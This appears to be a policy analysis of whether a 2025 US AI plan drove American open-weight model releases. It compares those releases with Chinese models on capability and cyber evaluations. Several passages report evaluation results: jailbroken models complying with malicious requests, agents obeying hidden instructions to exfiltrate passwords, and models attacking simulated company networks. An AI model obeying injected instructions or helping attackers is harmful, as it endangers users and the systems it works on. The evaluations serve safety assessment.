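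A threshold has a drawback when another developer ignores it. Once a Chinese company has published D, a rule that stops an American company from publishing C denies people C's benefits and prevents little harm. Companies have therefore qualified their thresholds. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models in some way. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. The conditions included that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that OpenAI would announce it and remain more protective than the other developer.

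Such clauses give open-weight releases an indirect effect that the formula for the plan leaves out. If the plan led a company to publish a highly capable model without durable safeguards, closed developers could cite the release as a reason to weaken their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues stress how hard it is for a company to verify a competitor's capabilities and safeguards. Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can download and test them, but a company would still have to show that weakening the safeguards on its own model, which may have more users, would not put more people at risk.

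Marginal risk is the right measure of what the plan changed. A threshold is better for judging whether total risk has become too high, even if no single release or policy accounts for most of the rise.

### Testing in proportion to distance from the frontier

Tse and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches. They would match a developer's testing to how its open-weight model compares with the best closed ones:

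- **Ahead of the closed frontier:** the most intensive evaluation before release, an audit by an outside organisation and continued monitoring afterwards.
- **Level with it:** standard evaluations and shared safety guidance.
- **Well behind it:** simplified evaluation and self-governance by companies and the open-model community.

This would spare small developers the cost of tests designed for the most capable models. It also offers a practical alternative to publishing everything at once. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, starting with selected security partners. It then widened access and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

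Distance from the frontier is a poor measure of danger by itself. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at 50 on an invented capability scale. If the closed frontier is at 45, an open-weight model at 30 is below that threshold. If the frontier moves to 75 and the open model to 60, the gap is still 15 points and the open model still qualifies for light testing, but it is now dangerous. This is a practical concern because estimates put open models a year or less behind the frontier. The open model adds risk even though the closed model is more capable, because the closed model's developer can restrict how people use it.

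Tse and colleagues partly address this with fixed "red lines" that would suspend a release regardless of its distance from the frontier. They would also set lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because outsiders can remove the safeguards, and have developers periodically review whether a run of releases has changed what is safe to publish. But total risk depends on every developer's releases, and each developer controls only its own. Williams and colleagues think a gradual, unnoticed build-up of risk is especially plausible if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

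## Whether the plan caused the American releases

The plan can have added risk only if it led developers to release models that they would otherwise have published later or kept closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the obvious candidate because OpenAI released it thirteen days after the plan and praised the plan that day, but OpenAI had begun working towards an open model months before the plan.

### From DeepSeek R1 to gpt-oss

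- **20 January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model, meaning one that works through intermediate steps before it answers.
- **23 January:** Trump signed the order that led to the plan.
- **31 January:** A Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing model weights. He replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", a remark that Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked to DeepSeek's success. The full answer, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, was more guarded. Altman added that some colleagues disagreed and that a new approach was "not our current highest priority".
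- **13 March:** OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the plan.
- **31 March:** Altman announced an open-weight reasoning model "in the coming months", as Crouse (2025) reported in *Developers Wanted*. The model was still in development, and OpenAI was asking programmers what they wanted from it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025).
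- **8 May:** "We want to open source very capable models," Altman (2025) told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Sam Altman*. A summary of the hearing, Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), records that he also told Senator Ted Budd to expect an open model later that year.
- **June:** Altman postponed the release from June to "later this summer", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025).
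- **11 July:** Altman postponed it again, this time without a new date. OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but wanted to run more safety tests, because weights "can't be pulled back" after release, as BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes him.
- **23 July:** The White House published the plan.
- **5 August:** OpenAI released gpt-oss.
- **7 August:** OpenAI released GPT-5, its new flagship, and kept it closed.

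### What OpenAI published

OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes, both of which handle only text. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights and the model uses only a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss, each layer uses four blocks per token, out of 128 in the larger model and 32 in the smaller one. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) and *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

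| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Weights used for each token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Memory needed | 80 GB (one data-centre chip) | 16 GB (a good laptop) |
| Closed OpenAI model with similar results | o4-mini | o3-mini |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 80.1% | 71.5% |

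The larger model fits on a single chip because OpenAI stored most of its weights in slightly more than four bits each. OpenAI released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the model, and added a usage policy.

OpenAI itself made the comparisons with o4-mini and o3-mini. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that the company declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese open models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, and left that to outsiders.

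A company needs less encouragement to publish a model when doing so is cheap and reveals little to its rivals, and both were true of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out salaries, experiments and the earlier research that the model drew on. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told his followers before the release that the models used only publicly known components, according to Goldman.

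### Whether the plan could have shaped gpt-oss

OpenAI itself connected the release to the plan. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published on the day of the release, OpenAI welcomed the plan's support for open-weight models and described its own as "designed to meet that moment" and to align with American policy priorities.

Taken literally, the claim that the plan caused OpenAI to release its open-weight models does not fit the dates. OpenAI had planned to launch them in the week of 14 July, before the plan came out, so it already considered them nearly ready. It could hardly have done all the necessary work in the thirteen days between the plan and the release. It had to train the models, teach them to reason and to refuse harmful requests, fine-tune the larger one for misuse as a test, and have three outside groups of experts review its method for that test. Before the launch,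 it had also worked with at least fourteen hosting services and software projects, including Amazon's cloud and Hugging Face, to make the models available.

The July postponement is much better evidence than the models' training data cutoff or the computing used to train them, because it shows that the model existed by then. The training data ends in June 2024, which shows only that training did not finish before that date. The main run used 2.1 million chip-hours, but it may not have taken long, since 10,000 chips would complete it in about nine days.

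OpenAI might instead have anticipated the plan. It knew from January that the White House was writing one, and it may have expected officials to favour open models. However, the January order did not mention them, and Semafor reported in July that the plan's support for them came as a surprise. OpenAI had publicly committed to releasing an open model almost four months before the plan. Altman said at the time that the company had been thinking about one "for a long time" but that other priorities had come first.

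The plan could have affected the date of OpenAI's release more easily than the decision to release. On 11 July Altman did not know how long the extra tests would take, and the plan's support for open models may have given OpenAI a reason to finish them quickly. But he had promised the model by the end of summer, about 22 September. If OpenAI would have kept that promise without the plan, the plan brought the release forward by seven weeks at most.

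OpenAI may also have timed gpt-oss to come out before GPT-5, which it released two days later. An open model comparable to o4-mini would probably have attracted less attention after that. Or OpenAI may simply have finished the tests.

The plan seems to have mattered more to how OpenAI presented gpt-oss than to the product itself, judging by where the company mentioned it. OpenAI praised the plan in a post from its global affairs team, which deals with governments. The main announcement, which is aimed at developers, does not include the plan among its reasons for the release. The reasons it gives are that open models help research, let people run AI on their own equipment, and reach organisations that cannot afford closed models.

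### Other reasons to publish

Competition from China is the most obvious alternative explanation. Altman made his "wrong side of history" remark eleven days after DeepSeek published R1, and developers around the world could build on R1 without paying OpenAI. In *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, Gordon presents OpenAI's release as a response to a flood of Chinese open models.

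OpenAI described the threat from Chinese competition differently to different audiences. In its March submission to the White House, which asked for government help, the company described DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. In May, when Senator Ted Cruz asked how significant DeepSeek was for the industry, Altman said it was "not a huge deal", according to Tiber Creek Group. Neither statement is neutral, but judging by the dates, Chinese competition is still a more likely cause of the American releases than the plan.

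Customer demand gave OpenAI another reason to release open models. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that businesses wanted the flexibility and transparency of open models, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify selling only closed ones as competitors caught up. Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* reports that the company was also pitching gpt-oss to countries that wanted to store data locally and depend less on cloud providers. The release also let Amazon offer OpenAI models for the first time. People who start with gpt-oss may later pay for OpenAI's closed models, which the announcement recommends to developers who need images, built-in tools or easy integration.

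The desire to sell chips explains some American releases, but it does little to explain OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI does not sell chips, although Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers helped make gpt-oss run well on their hardware. The motive fits Nvidia's own open models and Amazon's Ergo much better.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET, a former OpenAI board member, offers a more general explanation. According to Gordon, she told a conference in July 2025 that leading companies have a valuable product to protect, while companies that cannot compete at the frontier can publish a model to show how advanced they are. Her explanation fits DeepSeek well. Within one week, OpenAI opened a model similar to one it already sold and kept its new flagship closed.

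The plan could still have made a small contribution. Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, told Axios that OpenAI's release was critically important and pointed to the plan's call for American open models. His company hosts such models, so it had its own interest in promoting them. The plan gave people like him a shared argument for the release, which may have made it more popular in Washington, but OpenAI had already decided to release the models.

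### Meta's changes of course

Meta became more cautious about open releases even though the White House had just endorsed its approach. It had been the leading American publisher of open-weight models since 2023, so it should have been among the first companies to respond if official encouragement were a strong influence.

On 30 July 2025, a week after the plan came out, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an essay that "superintelligence", AI that surpasses people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from a laboratory it had created to catch up with its rivals, but did not release the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from the open Llama models. Zuckerberg promised,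 however, that the Muse family would include open models later.

Meta had commercial and safety reasons for the change. A news report carried by the radio station WDEZ said that the poor reception of its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, forced a change of strategy. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that the company cited safety when it declined to release Muse Spark's weights. The endorsement did not outweigh these reasons, since it offered Meta no money and Meta lost nothing by ignoring it.

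Then Meta reversed itself again. On 10 August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a computer with a single graphics card, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it did on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the size of that version as 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Two powerful Apple desktop computers can run it together, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

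Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which fits Toner's account of why companies that are behind publish their models. Zuckerberg gave a political reason, saying that a few companies should not control the most advanced AI. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that he also promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases. That promise answers part of the safety objection Meta raised in the spring, but a better procedure does not by itself make a model's weights less dangerous.

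A year after the plan, Zuckerberg still described American policy as an obstacle. In The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), he complains that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and says policy "must reduce this additional friction" if American open models are to lead. The plan's section on open models had not eased those restrictions.

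The administration's decision to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests may have helped Meta more directly. The same article reports that developers learned of the decision earlier in August 2026. It removed a possible source of delay and bad publicity before Meta published its strongest model. But Meta could have declined the tests anyway, and it had said in April that it intended to release open Muse models. The decision might have hastened the release of Muse Spark Open, but Meta would probably have released the model without it.

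### Companies that asked for the endorsement

Companies may instead have decided to publish models first and then asked the government to support them. OpenAI made such a request in its March 2025 submission, signed by its vice president of global affairs (Lehane 2025). The company called the choice between open and closed AI a "false choice" and argued that both would encourage other countries to build "on American rails". When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it quoted this passage as evidence that it had held the view consistently.

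Only two sentences of OpenAI's fifteen-page submission deal with whether models should be open, and they are in a section on exports. OpenAI asked at much greater length for protection from state AI laws, the right to train on copyrighted material, and help with data centres and power. The plan's longer case for open models, which covers startups, sensitive data and academic research, must have come from elsewhere, whether other companies, some of the other 10,000 comments or officials themselves.

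OpenAI's proposals on exports also conflicted with publishing weights. The submission recommended that China and a few countries aligned with it be "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems", yet people there can download gpt-oss. OpenAI had also asked that any controls on model weights leave room to promote American models abroad. For a company preparing an open release, government restrictions on weights would have been a much bigger problem than government silence on the subject.

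The plan's effect therefore depends on what the administration would have done otherwise. If the White House had said nothing about open models, OpenAI would almost certainly still have published gpt-oss, since it had announced the model before it knew what the plan would contain. But some officials' worries might have led the administration to urge companies to keep their weights from China. Compared with that alternative, the plan mattered a great deal, because OpenAI could well have dropped or weakened the release.

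The plan is better compared with government silence on open models than with a restrictive policy. No federal rule stopped American companies from publishing weights before July 2025, and they had been doing so for years. The Biden administration's review, published by NTIA in July 2024, had recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them. But a hostile policy was still possible, so the plan did remove some uncertainty, which would have mattered most to a company still deciding whether to invest in an open model.

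Releases and official support continued to reinforce each other. Gordon reported that about a week after gpt-oss came out, Kratsios said in South Korea that the United States was "committed to supporting" open-source and open-weight models. In 2026 Reflection AI and others pressed the White House for a new framework, and Zuckerberg asked for looser rules on data. A company's praise for the policy is weak evidence that the policy caused the company to release a model, because companies that want further help have a reason to give officials credit.

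### What the plan plausibly changed, release by release

The table covers the main American open-weight releases and projects from March 2025 to December 2026. The last column compares each with what would probably have happened if the plan had not mentioned open models.

| Model | Developer and date | Total weights | Link to federal policy | What the plan plausibly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
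| Gemma 3 | Google, March 2025 | 1 to 27 billion | None; came before the plan | Nothing |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Meta, April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion | None; came before the plan | Nothing |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, August 2025 | 21 and 117 billion | OpenAI praised the plan | Framing; perhaps timing, by weeks |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2, November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Federal grant that Kratsios tied to the plan | Little |
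| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, December 2025 | About 30 billion | Nvidia shares the cost of Ai2's federal project | Probably nothing |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, January 2026 | 400 billion | Arcee won an Energy Department partnership six months later | Probably nothing |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta, August 2026 | 30 billion | Zuckerberg asked for further changes in policy | Framing at most |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, October 2026 | 816 billion | As for Muse Glimmer; open models also exempt from federal tests | Framing; timing only through the later exemption |
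| Ergo | Amazon, December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | Amazon stressed customers' control | Probably nothing |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Arcee AI, announced July 2026 | Not applicable before release | Joint project with the Energy Department | Existence, if the later programme counts |
| Planned open models | Reflection AI, funded October 2025 | Not applicable before release | Pitched a framework to the White House in 2026 | Possibly existence |

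Most of these developers had published open-weight models before the plan. Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024, Ai2 released its first Olmo the same month, and Nvidia released a Nemotron model with 340 billion weights that June. A developer that already publishes regularly and has a reason to continue is unlikely to release its next model because of a few paragraphs of encouragement in the plan. Google, for example, can use small open models to attract developers to its other services while keeping its most capable Gemini models closed.

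Federal money is more likely than praise to get a model built. Ai2's grant may help it continue its work after Olmo 3, but the laboratory had released earlier versions without the grant. Arcee's project with the Energy Department would probably not exist without the government, though it came out of the Genesis Mission rather than the plan's section on open models.

Reflection AI is the hardest case to judge. It began by building coding agents, and in October 2025, less than three months after the plan, it raised $2 billion to develop open models at the frontier. Investors might have been more willing to fund that change because the White House had just declared American open models a national goal. But DeepSeek had also shown nine months earlier how much attention an open model could win, and many customers did not want to depend on a Chinese supplier. Reflection made its commitment after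 the plan, so the plan could have influenced that decision, unlike the decision to release gpt-oss, but the timing does not show by how much.

Presenting a model as serving national policy, as OpenAI did, does not itself add any capability, but it may lead more people to try the model or make it politically easier for the next company to publish one.

The plan might also have affected how capable a model companies were willing to open, but there is little evidence that it did. OpenAI kept GPT-5 closed in August 2025, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark the following April. The two largest American releases on the list, Muse Spark Open and Ergo, came more than a year after the plan. By then, Chinese developers had published strong models of their own and businesses had become more worried about the cost of closed ones. The plan may have made those decisions slightly easier, but the companies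 had stronger reasons for them.

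## Chinese and other open models available without the American releases

An American release adds little risk if people could already download an equally capable model from someone else. The main alternatives to American open models are Chinese, though some come from Europe, for example from the French company Mistral. Chinese developers improve their models every few months, so the added risk depends heavily on how good those models were when the American one was published.

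### What people could download in August 2025

Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 could have chosen one of three strong Chinese models instead. DeepSeek had updated its R1 reasoning model in May, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2 in July, and Alibaba had released a reasoning version of Qwen3 two days after the plan came out. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The ranges below show the statistical uncertainty in each score.

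| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | 135.3 to 148.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 140.6 | 137.2 to 147.3 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |

All four ranges overlap, so the index does not reliably separate gpt-oss from its Chinese rivals. Qwen3 scored highest, five points above gpt-oss-120b, which is about the gap between OpenAI's closed models o3-mini (141.6) and o4-mini (146.9). OpenAI had said that gpt-oss-120b performed similarly to o4-mini, but its score on this index is closer to o3-mini's.

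A general score can hide differences in the abilities that matter most for misuse. CAISI ran gpt-oss and R1-0528 through the same tests and published the results in December 2025, along with those of Kimi K2 Thinking, a later Moonshot model. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
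| CVE-Bench | Cyberattack | 42.2 | 36.0 | 50.5 |
| Cybench | Cyberattack | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 42.6 | 44.6 | 56.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 71.2 | 81.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 82.3 | 87.6 | 93.1 |

gpt-oss did clearly better than R1-0528 on cyberattack tasks, so it may have given attackers something new, even though it was weaker in science. But the evidence is incomplete because CAISI's table has no results for Qwen3 or the July version of Kimi K2, either of which could have been as good. The table may also understate the abilities of the models OpenAI released, because CAISI's GPQA score of 71.2% is close to the 71.5% that OpenAI reported for the smaller gpt-oss model and well below the 80.1% it reported for the larger one.

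By November, Kimi K2 Thinking had overtaken gpt-oss on one of the two cyber benchmarks but still trailed it on the other. Any extra help gpt-oss gave attackers had therefore shrunk within three months, though it may not have disappeared. The plan could explain only a small part of that help, since OpenAI had already promised to release the model by the end of the summer.

People without a server may have gained more. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a good laptop, and its GPQA score, as measured by OpenAI, is almost equal to the 72.6% that CAISI measured for the original R1, a far larger model. The comparison is rough because the two organisations may have used different settings. But frontier performance was already spreading to personal computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* overview page reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with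 frontier performance within a year or less.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability gap is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. During that time, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an unrestricted equivalent. Once an open-weight model matches the closed one, people can use the same abilities without the closed developer's monitoring or filters.

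Epoch AI measured the gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the highest-scoring open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up with an older model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations.

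For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on its release that November. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 had caught up with the frontier of five months earlier. Under the 5% rule, it might also count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which would shorten the gap.

The average gap was four months, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. The rule favours open models, because an open model can count as having caught up even if it is probably a little worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap rose to six months. The best open model scored eight points lower on average than the best closed one, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

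Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, since closed developers do not always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results that fit the second reason. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, scored 75% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of translating programs into other programming languages, the scores were 42% and 78%. The two tests involve different work, so familiarity with the public one is probably only part of the reason the gap is wider on PortBench.

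The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, measures the gap for hacking alone. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models in two ways:

- **Short tasks.** Each model had five attempts at each of 70 problems, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The problems ranged from ones that someone with a general technical background could solve to ones for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.
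- **A simulated company network.** In a test called "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out an attack of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been a leading model even when it was new.

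UK AISI concluded that the gap was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave less weight to the network result because it had fewer such tests, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The simulated network also has no active defenders. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared in the tests.

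Price also affects how many attacks someone can attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro could therefore be the better choice for a criminal with many badly defended targets, even though it is weaker than the Opus models.

Other evaluators give different estimates. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. It later found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in general abilities and to Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page, used an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older.

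| Evaluator | What it compared | Open model | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General ability, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | General ability, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
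| CAISI | Cyberattack, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Cyberattack, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattack, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ because the evaluators used different benchmarks, open models and criteria for judging two models equal. Together, the estimates support a gap of roughly four to eight months, but they don't clearly show whether it is widening or narrowing.

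A gap in months also gives little idea of how much stronger the newest closed models are. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, had not repeated them. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The strongest closed models gained the ability to run any code on the target machine, the most valuable result for an attacker, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on the whole benchmark, against Kimi K3's 32%.

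On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. They called the results preliminary, partly because Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark.

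### American and Chinese open models in late 2026

The plan's effect on risk depends more on the gap between American and Chinese open models than on the gap between open and closed models. In mid-2026 the Chinese models were ahead. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June, and Kimi K3 then beat it on cyber tests. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights and that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters.

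Meta's Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October, narrowed or closed the American lag behind Chinese open-weight models. Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model, a claim that does not cover Chinese models. Earlier models allow a rough comparison with GLM-5.2. The original closed Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April, between GPT-5.2 (153.7) and GPT-5.4 (156.1), the two models that CAISI and yaroslavvb found GLM-5.2 to match. If Muse Spark Open is about as good as the original, it is roughly level with GLM-5.2, which had already been available for four months. It could be better, since Meta built it from a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. The comparison covers only general ability, and Muse Spark Open could be stronger or weaker than GLM-5.2 at hacking or biology.

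GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, led Epoch AI's ranking of open models for cyber ability in October, and Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Amazon published Ergo eight days later. Amazon's comparison of Ergo with Claude Fable 5.2 does not establish how Ergo compares with GLM-5.4 or Kimi K3.

Hardware requirements make little difference to whether well-equipped users have an alternative to the American models. Kimi K3 is about two and a half times the size of Ergo and correspondingly harder to run. But GLM-5.4 builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights, slightly fewer than the 816 billion in Muse Spark Open, so an organisation with enough memory for the Meta model probably has enough for the Z.AI one. Most attackers who could use the largest American open models therefore already had an alternative of similar size and general ability.

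### Whether American models displace less safeguarded Chinese ones

Supporters of American open models go further and argue that publishing them reduces risk. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that businesses want cheap models they can modify and run themselves, which closed American models cannot offer. If American companies stop publishing open models, he argues, people around the world will use Chinese ones, which he considers more dangerous. He adds that American laboratories have the researchers and computing power to develop safeguards that are harder to remove, and that they could spread these through new releases and share them with China.

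CAISI's evaluations support the claim that Chinese safeguards are weaker. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open models since January 2025. Its article, which favours action against China's AI developers, says one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

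CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with clearly malicious hacking. The model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to develop working exploits in ten longer tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested.

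These results are weaker evidence about American open models than they appear, because CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of closed American models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tested with the filters that their developers run on their own servers. People who download Muse Spark Open can leave such filters out. CAISI also notes that its tests show only the minimum that a determined person could get from GLM-5.2. A Chinese and an American open model may differ little once someone has stripped the safeguards from both.

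The substitution argument also depends on who switches. A new release can reduce the danger from people who use whatever model is most popular, but a skilled attacker can still use any earlier model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese model is worth 60 points to a skilled attacker who removes its safeguards and 40 to a careless criminal who leaves them in place. An American company then publishes a model worth 55 points without its safeguards and 10 with them. A careless criminal who switches to the American model falls from 40 to 10, while the skilled attacker stays at 60 because the Chinese model is still available. If the American model were worth 70 points without its safeguards, the skilled attacker would switch and gain 10.

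Most serious harm would probably come from people willing to look for the best tool, so substitution mainly benefits ordinary users. In CAISI's simulations, software agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work, for example by sending out the user's passwords. Moving to a safer model reduces that risk for a business and its customers, but it does nothing to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

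Some evidence suggests that American models attract users. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss had at the same point, and 10% as many as DeepSeek R1, according to CAISI. These figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice R1's downloads in its first month. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person may download a model repeatedly and one copy may serve thousands of people. They also do not show whether the people who chose gpt-oss would otherwise have used a Chinese model, or whether they stopped using one. Cursor's developer wanted the strongest starting point for its coding model and built it on Kimi K2.5, which came out five months after gpt-oss, even though a popular American model was available.

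Substitution might reduce the danger from skilled attackers over a longer period, if Chinese companies lost so many users that they stopped publishing strong models. But competition could just as easily lead them to publish stronger ones to win users back. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards, which shows how much he thinks it would take for American models to lead. The 2025 plan offered neither the money nor the standards, so even if his argument is right, it supports his proposal more than it supports the plan.

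### What could slow the Chinese releases

The supply of new Chinese models became less certain in late 2026. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of advanced American computing power that overseas data centres provide to Chinese companies. Those companies had been renting abroad Nvidia chips that they could not import. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the rule applies above roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

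The threshold still allows developers to train smaller models. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model, which would take 750 H100s about four months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took about twice as much computation as gpt-oss, which would mean about eight months on the same chips at the same efficiency. A model the size of Z.AI's planned GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, would probably take much longer. The rule therefore has the most effect on the largest models, which are also the most likely to add dangerous capabilities.

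Data centres already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, VOA reports, and the department will decide each case separately. How much computing Chinese developers lose will depend on how strictly it rules.

American companies have also become better at blocking distillation. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Both companies have a commercial interest in portraying their rivals as copyists, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 is weak at exploiting software flaws. That would make sense if Moonshot did rely on distillation, because the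 public versions of American models block much of that work and so provide few examples to learn from.

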